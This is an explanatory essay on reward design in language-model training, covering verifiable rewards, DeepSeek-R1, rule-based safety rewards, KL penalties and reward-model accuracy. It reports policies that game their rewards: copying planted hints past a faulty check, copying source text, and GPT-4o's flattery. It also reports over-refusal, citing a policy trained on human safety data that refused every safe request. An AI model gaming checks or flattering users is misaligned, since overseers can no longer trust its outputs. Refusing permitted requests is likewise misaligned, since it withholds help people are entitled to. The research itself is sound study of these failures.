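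AI labels also make custom classifiers cheaper. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 labelled comments for about a tenth of a cent each, compared with 8.3 cents for a person, so 5,000 labels cost about $5 instead of $416. Price is therefore a much weaker reason than it was in 2019 to borrow a classifier trained on the wrong kind of text. A developer can have the policy's own outputs labelled for the intended goal, as classes or comparisons, probably for less than it costs to train the policy.

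People still have to decide what the labels should mean. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes giving language models nearly the same guidelines as human annotators receive, along with up to eight labelled pairs as examples. People have to write those guidelines and check that the examples are right.

AI labels also tend to be less noisy but more biased than human labels, according to a rule of thumb in Lambert's book on RLHF, as summarised by its publisher, Manning. The judge in Banerjee and colleagues' study gave the same answer in 92% of its votes on an average helpfulness pair, but a judge can be consistently wrong, and a policy can learn to exploit consistent errors.

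This may be one reason companies still pay for human labels. Lambert writes that AI preference data performs about as well in academic work, but the leading developers still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of each goes into the latest models.

A hosted AI judge can also change without notice, as Perspective did. Banerjee and colleagues used only models with downloadable weights, partly so that no company could update one during the experiment. They couldn't keep the prices from changing, and the provider's current price list no longer includes those models.

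## When is a fixed reward the better choice?

A fixed reward is the better choice when passing the check is nearly the same as meeting the goal, wrong outputs rarely pass even after heavy optimization, and people would judge outputs no better than the check does. Maths problems with known answers come closest to meeting all three conditions. Some narrow safety rules come fairly close, although OpenAI got its best balance of safety and helpfulness by adding such rules to a learned reward.

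### How rare do errors have to be?

A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running a program on a set of tests. In the simplest case, an answer earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. All passing answers therefore earn the same reward, including any that are wrong.

The formula for the ideal policy shows what follows. With β at 0.1, it multiplies the starting probability of every passing answer by e^10, or about 22,000, before rescaling. Failing answers almost disappear, but the ratio of correct answers to wrong ones that pass stays the same on each problem. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are wrong but pass, on both an easy problem and a hard one:

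| Problem | Correct before | Wrong but passing before | Correct after | Wrong but passing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 1% | 98% | 2% |
| Hard | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 91% |

The check is 99% accurate on the starting model's answers to both problems, but training works well on the easy problem and mostly teaches a wrong answer on the hard one. For training to work well, the check's errors must be rare compared with correct answers, and correct answers are themselves rare on hard problems.

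If the goal is sound reasoning, a lucky guess also counts as an error. Half of blind guesses pass on a yes-or-no question, but very few pass when the answer is a three-digit number.

### Why DeepSeek used fixed checks for reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek used verifiable rewards on a large scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, learned from fixed rewards alone. It received one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning between the required tags. A program checked maths problems by comparing the final answer with the known one, and coding problems by running the model's code on test cases.

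R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each question. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers were correct and all had the same formatting, each correct answer would get +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Over 10,400 steps, the checks scored about 5.3 million answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

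The KL penalty was very weak (coefficient 0.001), and its reference was reset to the latest policy every 400 steps. This did little to limit how far the policy could move from the starting model, so the reward had to stay reliable on text very different from that model's.

Guo and colleagues avoided neural reward models for reasoning because they had found that large-scale training made them prone to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces how research projects developed, adds that DeepSeek also dropped the idea of rewarding individual reasoning steps because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct.

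Their published example of reward hacking involves a reward model for helpfulness. As training continued, the policy scored higher on the reward model but got worse at problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. This supports their caution about learned rewards in general, but it doesn't show how quickly a reward model for mathematics would have failed.

Fixed checks also take work to build. For some coding problems, DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate test inputs. The researchers then removed invalid tests and chose those that exposed faults in known incorrect solutions. Weak tests would have let more wrong programs pass.

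### Where DeepSeek still used learned rewards

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the second model, R1, the researchers added another fixed reward, the share of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but made its coding slightly worse. The correctness check had left out part of the goal that a simple formula could measure.

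No such formula exists for general helpfulness, so Guo and colleagues trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. They used DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model, instead of a person to compare the responses in each pair. They ran each comparison four times with the order of the responses randomized, and kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset to make the reward model less likely to favour long answers.

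For safety, DeepSeek trained a second model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. This model was a classifier, but it had little in common with an off-the-shelf toxicity detector, because language models wrote the responses and the labels followed DeepSeek's own guidelines.

The researchers used these learned rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final reinforcement learning stage, because longer training against them risked reward hacking. Fixed checks continued to score the reasoning problems. The table compares R1-Zero with R1 just before and after that final stage. For the last two rows, another language model compared answers to general requests.

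| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 before the final stage | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard | 53.6% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

Trained with fixed checks alone, R1-Zero came close to the final model's level in mathematics but did badly on general requests. Much of the later improvement on general requests came from imitating good examples. The final stage, which combined learned and fixed rewards, then added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on ArenaHard. We can't credit the whole gain to the learned rewards, but they were the part aimed at general requests.

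Guo and colleagues say a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing. For these tasks, they relied on human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

### A check that rewarded wrong answers

Fixed checks can be exploited too. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a language model against a deliberately faulty check. The share of answers that passed the check rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

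These figures come from an artificial task that made cheating very easy. The model had to write a twelve-digit answer by replacing each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a table in the prompt. The check covered only the last two digits of the answer. Every prompt also included a hint whose last two digits were right but whose first ten contained at least one error, so copying the hint always produced a wrong answer that passed the check.

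The researchers also taught the model to cheat before reinforcement learning by showing it examples of correct answers, copied hints and answers that fail the check. The model was Qwen2-0.5B, which is small, with about half a billion parameters. When reinforcement learning began, 39.1% of its answers were already wrong but passed the check, and a smaller share were correct. Training then used GRPO without a KL penalty, for only 20 rounds and 320 answers. All five repeats had the same outcome.

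The experiment therefore doesn't estimate how often real checks fail, but it does show that the damage can exceed what the ideal-policy formula predicts. Under that formula, the ratio of correct to wrong passing answers on each prompt would have stayed the same. If that ratio was similar across prompts, about 44% of answers would have ended up correct. Instead, the share of passing answers that were wrong grew from 56% to 98%.

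One likely reason is that copying a hint works the same way on every prompt, so an update that makes copying more common on one problem makes it more common on all of them. Moya and colleagues describe this with an equation for z, the logarithm of the ratio of wrong passing answers to correct ones:

rate of change of z = p(1 − p) · [(h − g)·(g − n) + w|h − g|²]

Here p is the share of answers that pass, and w is the share of passing answers that are wrong. Changing the model's parameters in the direction of the vector h makes wrong passing answers more common. The vector g does the same for correct answers, and n for failing answers.

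The second term in the bracket is never negative and grows with w, so wrong answers that are already common tend to become more common. The first term can be negative if learning to answer correctly also moves the model away from the shortcut. If it is negative enough, the wrong share shrinks.

The share of passing responses that are wrong at the start can therefore decide the outcome. In a simpler simulation, where a policy chose from a fixed list of responses, the researchers varied this share. At 50%, correctness fell throughout training. At 30%, it rose and then fell. At 10%, it rose together with the reward throughout the recorded period. This is encouraging for checks whose errors start out rare, as long as training doesn't introduce a new shortcut later.

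Shortcuts also appear in less artificial tasks. Moya and colleagues cite a study in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. After training with verifiable rewards, the models often just listed each example's label. Their answers passed because the check only tested whether they labelled those examples correctly.

The rewards recorded during training can't reveal this problem, because when two answers both pass, the check gives no information about which one is wrong, however many answers it scores. Moya and colleagues therefore audited some of the passing answers for correctness and used the results to adjust each update. The final answers were correct 97.2% of the time when they audited every passing answer, and 95.2% of the time when they audited a quarter of them, about 72 per training run. Even this small number of audits helped a great deal, though the audits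 in this task were never wrong, which human auditors could not promise.

### Written rules for safe answers

A safety policy can also nearly meet the conditions, because the developer decides what counts as a good answer. If the policy requires a short apology and no lecture, a check for those two things covers most of the goal.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, turned such a policy into a reward at OpenAI. They broke it into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. The reward added these probabilities, each with its own weight, to the score of a reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness:

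total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a number computed from the answer, usually the probability that one statement about it is true, and each w is the weight on that number. To set the weights, the researchers generated answers of known quality and required each better answer to have a total score at least 1 point above each worse one. Suppose the helpfulness model gives instructions for a crime a score of 3 and a polite refusal a score of 1. The refusal's score from the rules must then be at least 3 points higher than that of the instructions. There are only about 20 weights for each type of request, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop.

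The rules and weights stayed fixed during training, unlike the rubrics that some later projects updated along with the policy. But the grader was a language model and could be wrong. The largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly, compared with 44% for the smallest. The researchers refined the grader's instructions using 518 answers they had labelled themselves.

They compared the result with a policy trained only for helpfulness and with one whose reward model had also learned from human safety ratings. Members of the research team then judged the answers without knowing which model had written them:

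| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness plus human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules gave the best balance, but human data gave the safest policy, so anyone who considers an unsafe answer much worse than an unnecessary refusal might still choose human data. The combined score also makes the helpfulness-only policy look safer than it was. On a separate set of unsafe requests from real conversations, only 69% of that policy's answers had no unsafe content, compared with 96% for the policy trained with rules and nearly 100% for the one trained on human data.

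The project also shows that comparison data can leave out information that a rule includes. The first policy trained on human safety data refused every safe request in the test. Only a third of the training examples for safe requests included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model hadn't learned that refusing them was bad. The researchers had to add more examples of bad refusals before they could use the data. A rule against refusing safe requests penalises such a refusal as soon as the policy writes one.

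Annotators could also depart from the goal without noticing. For messages about self-harm, some annotators favored answers that gave an American suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help people in other countries.

These results don't show that people are worse judges of safety in general. The annotators were applying a policy that OpenAI had already written, and researchers who knew that policy well judged the final test, so people had little chance to add anything the rules lacked. Mu and colleagues expect rules to work less well for tasks like essay writing, where it is much harder to write down what makes a response good. They suggest rules for clear requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human comparisons for qualities such as coherence.

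### Perspective for toxicity, people for long answers

Wu and colleagues similarly kept Perspective, an existing toxicity classifier, as the reward for reducing toxicity, but collected human feedback to train a model to answer questions in a paragraph or so. Toxicity was the only fault they wanted to remove in the first task. A good long answer has to be relevant, accurate and complete, and Perspective doesn't measure those qualities.

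The toxicity reward reduced toxicity without much damage to fluency. Perplexity was 9.6 for the untrained model, 9.8 after training on sentence-by-sentence scores and 11.8 after training on whole-text scores. Wu and colleagues didn't train a toxicity reward on human feedback, so the experiment shows that Perspective was a usable reward but not that it was better than a learned one.

For the long answers, the researchers trained three reward models on the errors workers had marked. Two were classifiers, which gave +1 to a passage without an error and −1 to a passage with one. The third learned to tell which of two answers left out less. It predicted the better answer 71% of the time, while a model trained on the same workers' overall preferences was right 57% of the time. Both kinds of feedback took workers about six minutes per question.

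In a human evaluation, workers preferred the policy trained on the three specific rewards for 30.5% of questions and the policy trained on overall preferences for 24.5%. They called the rest ties. The advantage is small, but it suggests that people can give more useful feedback when they look for particular faults than when they pick a favourite.

Each specific reward was safe only when used with the others. Without the relevance reward, answers grew from about 102 tokens to 179 because the policy copied large amounts of source text. Without the accuracy reward, the policy answered directly, ignored the sources and made up many facts. Each classifier covered only part of the goal, even though the classifiers had learned from text like the policy's own and from project-specific instructions.

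### A classifier in place of a person

Researchers also use fixed classifiers to simulate human raters when comparing training methods, because a classifier can score every output cheaply and consistently.

The film-review test of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) used a downloaded sentiment classifier in this way, much like the simulated labeller of 2019. The researchers trained policies on comparisons labelled by the classifier and plotted each policy's average classifier score against its KL divergence from the starting model. Across 22 training runs with several methods, DPO reached the highest scores for a given divergence, beating even versions of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's score.

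All three conditions hold automatically in such a test. The classifier's score is the goal by definition, so the classifier can't be wrong and no person could judge better. This makes the test a good way to compare DPO with PPO, but it can't show whether people would find the reviews that the classifier scores as positive to be positive.

The researchers had no known true reward for summaries and dialogue, so they used GPT-4 as the judge instead and checked its choices against people's for some of the summaries. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4's choices matched theirs in 67% to 70% of those comparisons, depending on its instructions, and people agreed with each other in 65%.

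## Which lessons from classifier rewards held for preference training, and which misled?

Two lessons held for preference training. The policy should stay near its starting model, and it should be graded with something other than the reward it was trained on. Four others misled, at least in their strong form: that an exploited reward produces gibberish, that a KL penalty is enough protection, that a more accurate reward model is always better to train against, and that asking people directly can't supply enough feedback. Researchers published some of these lessons at the time, and others were drawn in hindsight. The oldest come from work on rewards that were fixed formulas rather than classifiers.

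### Staying near the starting model

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, drew the lesson about the starting model three years before Ziegler and colleagues' experiments. They trained a small network to predict the next note in 30,000 songs. Then they used reinforcement learning to make its melodies follow rules based on a composition textbook, such as staying in key and not playing the same note over and over. They knew the rules were an incomplete account of good music, and warned that hand-written rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". So they kept a frozen copy of the original network and trained the new one to maximise

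E[r]/c − KL(new network ‖ original network)

where E[r] is the average reward and c is a constant. Multiplying by c gives the average reward minus c times the KL divergence. This is the objective that Ziegler and colleagues later used for language, with c in place of β.

A network trained on the rules alone forgot the songs. The original network gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, no better than random choice among the 38 possible actions. The penalised networks stayed closer to the original and still fixed its worst habit. Excessively repeated notes fell from 63% of the total to almost none, and listeners significantly preferred the new melodies to the original network's. (Listeners didn't judge the network trained on rules alone, so we don't know how bad it sounded.)

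In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) then applied the penalty to chatbots. Most of their rewards came from how people responded, including the sentiment of their replies, the length of the conversation and the number of times they typed "ha". Another reward was for asking questions. Without the penalty, one chatbot asked a question every turn and filled its 30-token limit with phrases like "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, chatbots wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. People rated these chatbots' fluency between 3.2 and 3.7 out of 7, compared with 1.9 to 2.5 for the versions without the penalty.

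The chatbots trained with the penalty drew more positive reactions than the model they started from, but people didn't rate their quality any higher. Jaques and colleagues attributed this to the rewards, which didn't fully cover what makes a conversation good. The penalty preserved the starting model's fluency, but it couldn't make up for the qualities the rewards left out.

Ziegler and colleagues credited both papers when they used the penalty in preference training, where it is still standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a guard against errors in the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes it in the basic training objective and adds that reward hacking worsens as the policy's outputs drift from the text the reward model learned from. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes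 a less restrictive constraint but still describes the per-token penalty as widely adopted.

The penalty also helps preserve the starting model's faults. Suppose 1% of its replies are abusive, and their reward is 0.5 lower than that of the rest. The formula for the ideal policy implies that training with β at 0.1 cuts the abusive share to about 0.007%, but training with β at 0.5 cuts it only to 0.37%. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that, near the optimum, making bad outputs rarer than this must lower the objective that training is meant to maximise. Staying close to the starting model is therefore good advice only if that model is already fairly good.

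### Exploits that read like normal text

The lesson that exploiting a reward produces gibberish is largely hindsight, since nobody seems to have published it as a rule. But it was a natural conclusion from early experiments, including the chatbot's broken questions and the strings of happy words that the Amazon review classifier scored highly. Ziegler and colleagues came close to stating it when they wrote that flipping the reward "would usually produce incoherent text".

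They wrote this about the bug that made their policy produce only sexually explicit text. Reversing the sign of the usual KL-penalised reward gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards the policy both for writing what labellers dislike and for moving away from natural language. That is presumably the case they expected to end in incoherence. Their bug reversed the sign of the KL term as well, so it became a penalty again:

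−r − β log(π/ρ)

The ideal policy for this objective is proportional to ρ · e^(−r/β). It favours the lowest-scoring text among what the starting model might plausibly write. The resulting text was fluent but about as bad as possible by the labellers' instructions.

The researchers were asleep while the policy trained and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. An automatic fluency check would not have detected it. They suggested letting any labeller stop a run, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets assembly-line workers signal a problem.

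The reward model had correctly learned what labellers disliked, and the training code optimized for it, so the bug wasn't an exploit. The bug shows that a KL penalty keeps text readable whatever is being rewarded. The summarizers that copied whole sentences and the flattering version of GPT-4o are closer to real exploits, and their text was also fluent.

*Sequence Tutor* showed an early sign of this. In a second experiment, a network wrote molecules as strings of letters and earned reward for ones that were valid, drug-like and easy to make. The researchers noticed that the network could exploit the reward by repeatedly writing the one-letter molecule "N" or a long chain of carbon atoms, so they added penalties for both. The finished network still tended to produce simple molecules with a lot of carbon. Its average score on one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42, even though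 that measure was part of the reward. Carbon was already very common in the training data, so the KL penalty did little to discourage these molecules.

Gibberish is still a useful warning sign when training has no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, the remaining exploits are mostly outputs that are likely under the starting model, which makes them harder to notice.

### Is a KL penalty enough?

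Researchers usually described the penalty as a way to limit damage. The stronger version of the lesson, that a penalty of the right size makes an imperfect reward safe, also came in hindsight. But many projects relied on the penalty as their main protection, so it matters how well it works.

Gao and colleagues found that penalizing a policy for moving away from its starting model gave very little benefit beyond what stopping early would provide. They trained policies with several sizes of penalty, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. Larger penalties made the policy settle closer to the starting model, but the gold reward at any given distance was the same with or without a penalty. The learned reward model's score at a given distance was higher with a penalty, so an experimenter who watched only that score would have thought the penalty was helping.

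Stopping early can be very valuable because the gold reward eventually falls. But the penalty doesn't show where that reward peaks, so the experimenter still has to use some other check on quality to choose a good β.

This result is tentative because Gao and colleagues saw some evidence that it could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They also point out that PPO's limit on each update indirectly slows the policy's drift from the starting model, so even their runs without a KL penalty were somewhat restrained. This indirect effect seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they didn't know why.

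"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns against using KL divergence to measure how hard a method has optimized. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N sampling to reach a similar reward. A small, well-aimed change could alter a policy's behaviour a lot, and a large change might be unrelated to the reward. A KL limit of 10 nats therefore doesn't correspond to any fixed level of safety.

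### When rare errors are enormous

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail completely. They treat the reward as the sum of an output's true value and an error. The failure requires a heavy-tailed error, one whose probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. If the true value isn't also heavy-tailed, some policies can have an arbitrarily high average reward and almost no divergence from the starting model, yet produce output no better than that model's.

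Suppose the chance that the starting model's output has a reward above t is 1/t³. A new policy produces such outputs with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before:

| Reward threshold t | Starting model's chance of exceeding it | New policy's chance | Gain in average reward | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | About 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | About 15 | 0.15 |
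| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | About 15 | 0.002 |

Raising the threshold makes the exploit rarer but its reward larger, so the average reward stays high while the divergence shrinks towards zero. In the last row, 99.99% of the output is the same as before. If the high rewards are all errors, the policy has gained 15 points without improving. No fixed β prevents this, because the penalty is β times the divergence, which can be arbitrarily small.

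If the reward instead has an exponential tail, so that the chance of a reward above t is e^(−t), the same method adds about 10 nats of divergence in every row and gains about 10 points. Extreme outputs are then so improbable that producing them even occasionally adds a lot of divergence.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but training may not find them. They think the reward and the divergence would more likely both grow large. A bounded reward also rules out the failure, so a toxicity reward between 0 and 1 is safe from it, but a reward model's unbounded score may not be. However, bounding a reward can create new errors when the true stakes are extreme. If a trading program's reward could not fall below some limit, a huge loss would be penalized no more than a smaller loss that reached the limit.

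They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, although the 7-billion-parameter model gave ambiguous results on random tokens. A search for high-scoring strings found one with a score of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. This string was so improbable that using it in 1% of outputs would have required 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every possible string, so they can't rule out larger errors.

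If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then in theory weakening the KL penalty can raise average quality without limit. But independence rarely seems to hold. Flattery, for instance, can raise an answer's score while making the answer worse. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, although OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why preference training has worked as well as it has.

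For ordinary reward models, dependence is probably the more pressing problem. It requires only that the reward overrate a quality the starting model already produces fairly often, even if no score is absurdly high.

Some newer methods try to keep the policy where the reward is accurate, rather than close to where it began. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the policy's parameters barely affect the reward. It reports better results than a KL penalty in three settings: preference rewards, rule-based maths rewards and a language model as judge. It also finds that periodically replacing the penalty's reference model with the current policy leads to flatter regions and a more accurate reward. DeepSeek similarly reset its reference every 400 steps, so the penalty no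 longer kept the policy near the original model.

### A more accurate reward can be slower to learn from

Accuracy on held-out examples is a standard way to judge a classifier, and most benchmarks for reward models use it too. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of data, and found weak evidence for this. The Sudoku classifier had already shown that high accuracy can hide a fatal error. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that even a reward model that never ranks two answers wrongly can be a poor one to train against.

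Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas learning also depends on the distance between them. Razin and colleagues measure this distance with reward variance:

Var[r(x,y)] = ½ E[(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))²]

Here y and y′ are two answers the current policy samples for the same prompt x. The variance is low if the reward model gives similar scores to the answers the policy is likely to write.

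Suppose a policy chooses between two answers with equal probability. One reward model scores the better answer 0.52 and the worse one 0.50, and another scores them 0.80 and 0.20. Both models are perfectly accurate because they rank the answers correctly, but their reward variances are 0.0001 and 0.09. In the simplest policy, where each answer has its own adjustable parameter, the gradient on that parameter is the answer's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. For the better answer, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 under the first model and 30 times as large under the second, at 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15.

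Multiplying the first model's scores by 30 would fix this example, so Razin and colleagues put all their rewards on a common scale before comparing them. On that scale, a reward model has low variance when it gives similar scores to the answers the policy currently writes. It might clearly separate excellent answers from good ones, but that doesn't help a policy that so far writes only mediocre ones.

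They proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long, if nothing else changes. They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow, while training with a very inaccurate one can be fast if it scores one good answer far above the rest. The second proof covers only the simple kind of policy in the example, and both assume exact gradients, which nobody can compute for a real language model.

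Their experiments used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but shrank the differences between scores. The table leaves out two of the mixtures:

| Reward | Variance on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the public answers |
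|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from the public answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with smaller differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with small differences between scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward model could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward. After one pass, improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

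These correlations come from only a few rewards, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow. They acknowledge that accuracy and improvement aren't always negatively related. With longer training, the learned rewards also stopped helping sooner, and the true reward could begin to fall.

Reward accuracy still matters. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained on accurate rewards usually reached a given level of quality while diverging less from the starting model. For best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice. Of the four public reward models they tested, the one with the highest variance led to the largest gain in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best policies.

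The text used to measure accuracy also matters. The reward model trained on the policy's own answers was the most accurate on the text it would have to score, but a benchmark made from the public answers would have ranked it last of the five. The best public reward model also varied by policy. These results fit the EvoLM experiment, where a frozen Skywork reward model was the most accurate on a benchmark but produced the weakest policy.

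(Gradient regularization favours flat regions, while Razin and colleagues warn that a flat objective slows learning. The two can both be right. A policy needs clear differences in reward at the start of training, but it may be safer if it finishes where small changes make little difference.)

### Grading with the same tool

Accuracy on a benchmark can't guarantee a good policy, so someone has to check the policy itself. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) concluded from toxicity research that a measuring tool must be independent of the systems it evaluates. Of the 241 papers in its review, 29 used Perspective to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. Some projects used it at more than one stage. For example, DExperts, a method for steering a model away from toxic text, used Perspective's scores for both its training labels and its evaluation.

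Measuring toxicity with the same classifier used for training can overstate the improvement. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are toxic and the classifier detects 80% of them, so the measured rate is 8%. After training, the classifier detects toxicity in only 1% of outputs, but the toxic outputs it misses have grown from 2% to 4% of the total. The measured rate has fallen from 8% to 1%, while the true rate has fallen from 10% to 5%.

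Filtering can also make a model worse at African-American English. Testing the model's toxicity with the same classifier can't reveal this, because the classifier scores only the text that the model writes.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* is a position paper, and it acknowledges that its account of this feedback loop rests on qualitative evidence and the literature review. It doesn't measure how much any error grew. Its logic is still sound, and Ziegler and colleagues had given a similar warning about preference training seven years earlier, when they cautioned against judging a policy with the same labellers who had trained it.

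The copied summaries and GPT-4o's flattery are good reasons to take the warning seriously. In each case, asking people a different question would have helped more than collecting more answers to the same one.

Testing a policy with a different tool doesn't always make the test independent. Detoxify may not be an independent check on a policy trained against Perspective, because its developers trained it on data from competitions run by Jigsaw, which also makes Perspective. Benchmarks of toxic comments often come from the same source, so agreement with them mostly shows that a classifier has learned Jigsaw's way of labelling. Gao and colleagues raise a similar concern about reward models, which may be substantially correlated with one another. For example, two reward models trained on choices from one pool of labellers could easily both give high scores to copied sentences.

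Jaques and colleagues could see that the rewards in their 2019 chatbot study were an imperfect guide to quality because they had also asked people for ratings. Among the ten best conversations for each chatbot, one penalised version drew the most positive reactions, although people had given it lower overall ratings than the other penalised versions.

### Asking people directly

The same study also concluded that asking people to label good replies "does not scale" and that their natural reactions were a better source of feedback, a lesson that soon looked wrong. Users could vote each reply up or down, but rarely did. A chatbot trained on the votes received an average total of 13.0 out of 35 in later ratings, compared with 15.4 for one trained on the sentiment of users' replies. The margins of error overlap, so the difference is uncertain.

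Later that year, Ziegler and colleagues paid people for 5,000 explicit choices, trained a reward model on them, and got good results. The chatbot study had used voluntary votes directly as rewards. The lesson held for voluntary votes but not for paid comparisons.

Natural reactions turned out to have problems too, as Meta found when it trained a chatbot on users' hearts.

| Lesson | Evidence from preference training | Verdict |
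|---|---|---|
| Keep the policy near its starting model | The KL penalty keeps text fluent and is still standard in 2026 | Held, if the starting model is already fairly good |
| Grade a system with something other than its reward | Labellers approved of copied summaries, and user approval didn't reveal GPT-4o's flattery | Held, but a new tool can share the old one's errors |
| An exploited reward produces gibberish | The sign-flip bug produced fluent but very bad text, and copied summaries and flattery were fluent too | Misled once a KL penalty was in use |
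| A KL penalty is enough | Gao and colleagues found that it acted like early stopping, and Kwa and colleagues proved that it can fail when errors are heavy-tailed | Misled as a guarantee, though the first result may depend on settings and the second on conditions that tested reward models don't clearly meet |
| A more accurate reward model is a better one to train against | Razin and colleagues found that a perfectly accurate reward with low variance improved a policy slowly | Half right: accuracy limits exploitation, but the policy also needs clear differences between its own answers |
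| Asking people directly doesn't scale | Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 paid comparisons for a style task | Misled, except about voluntary votes |
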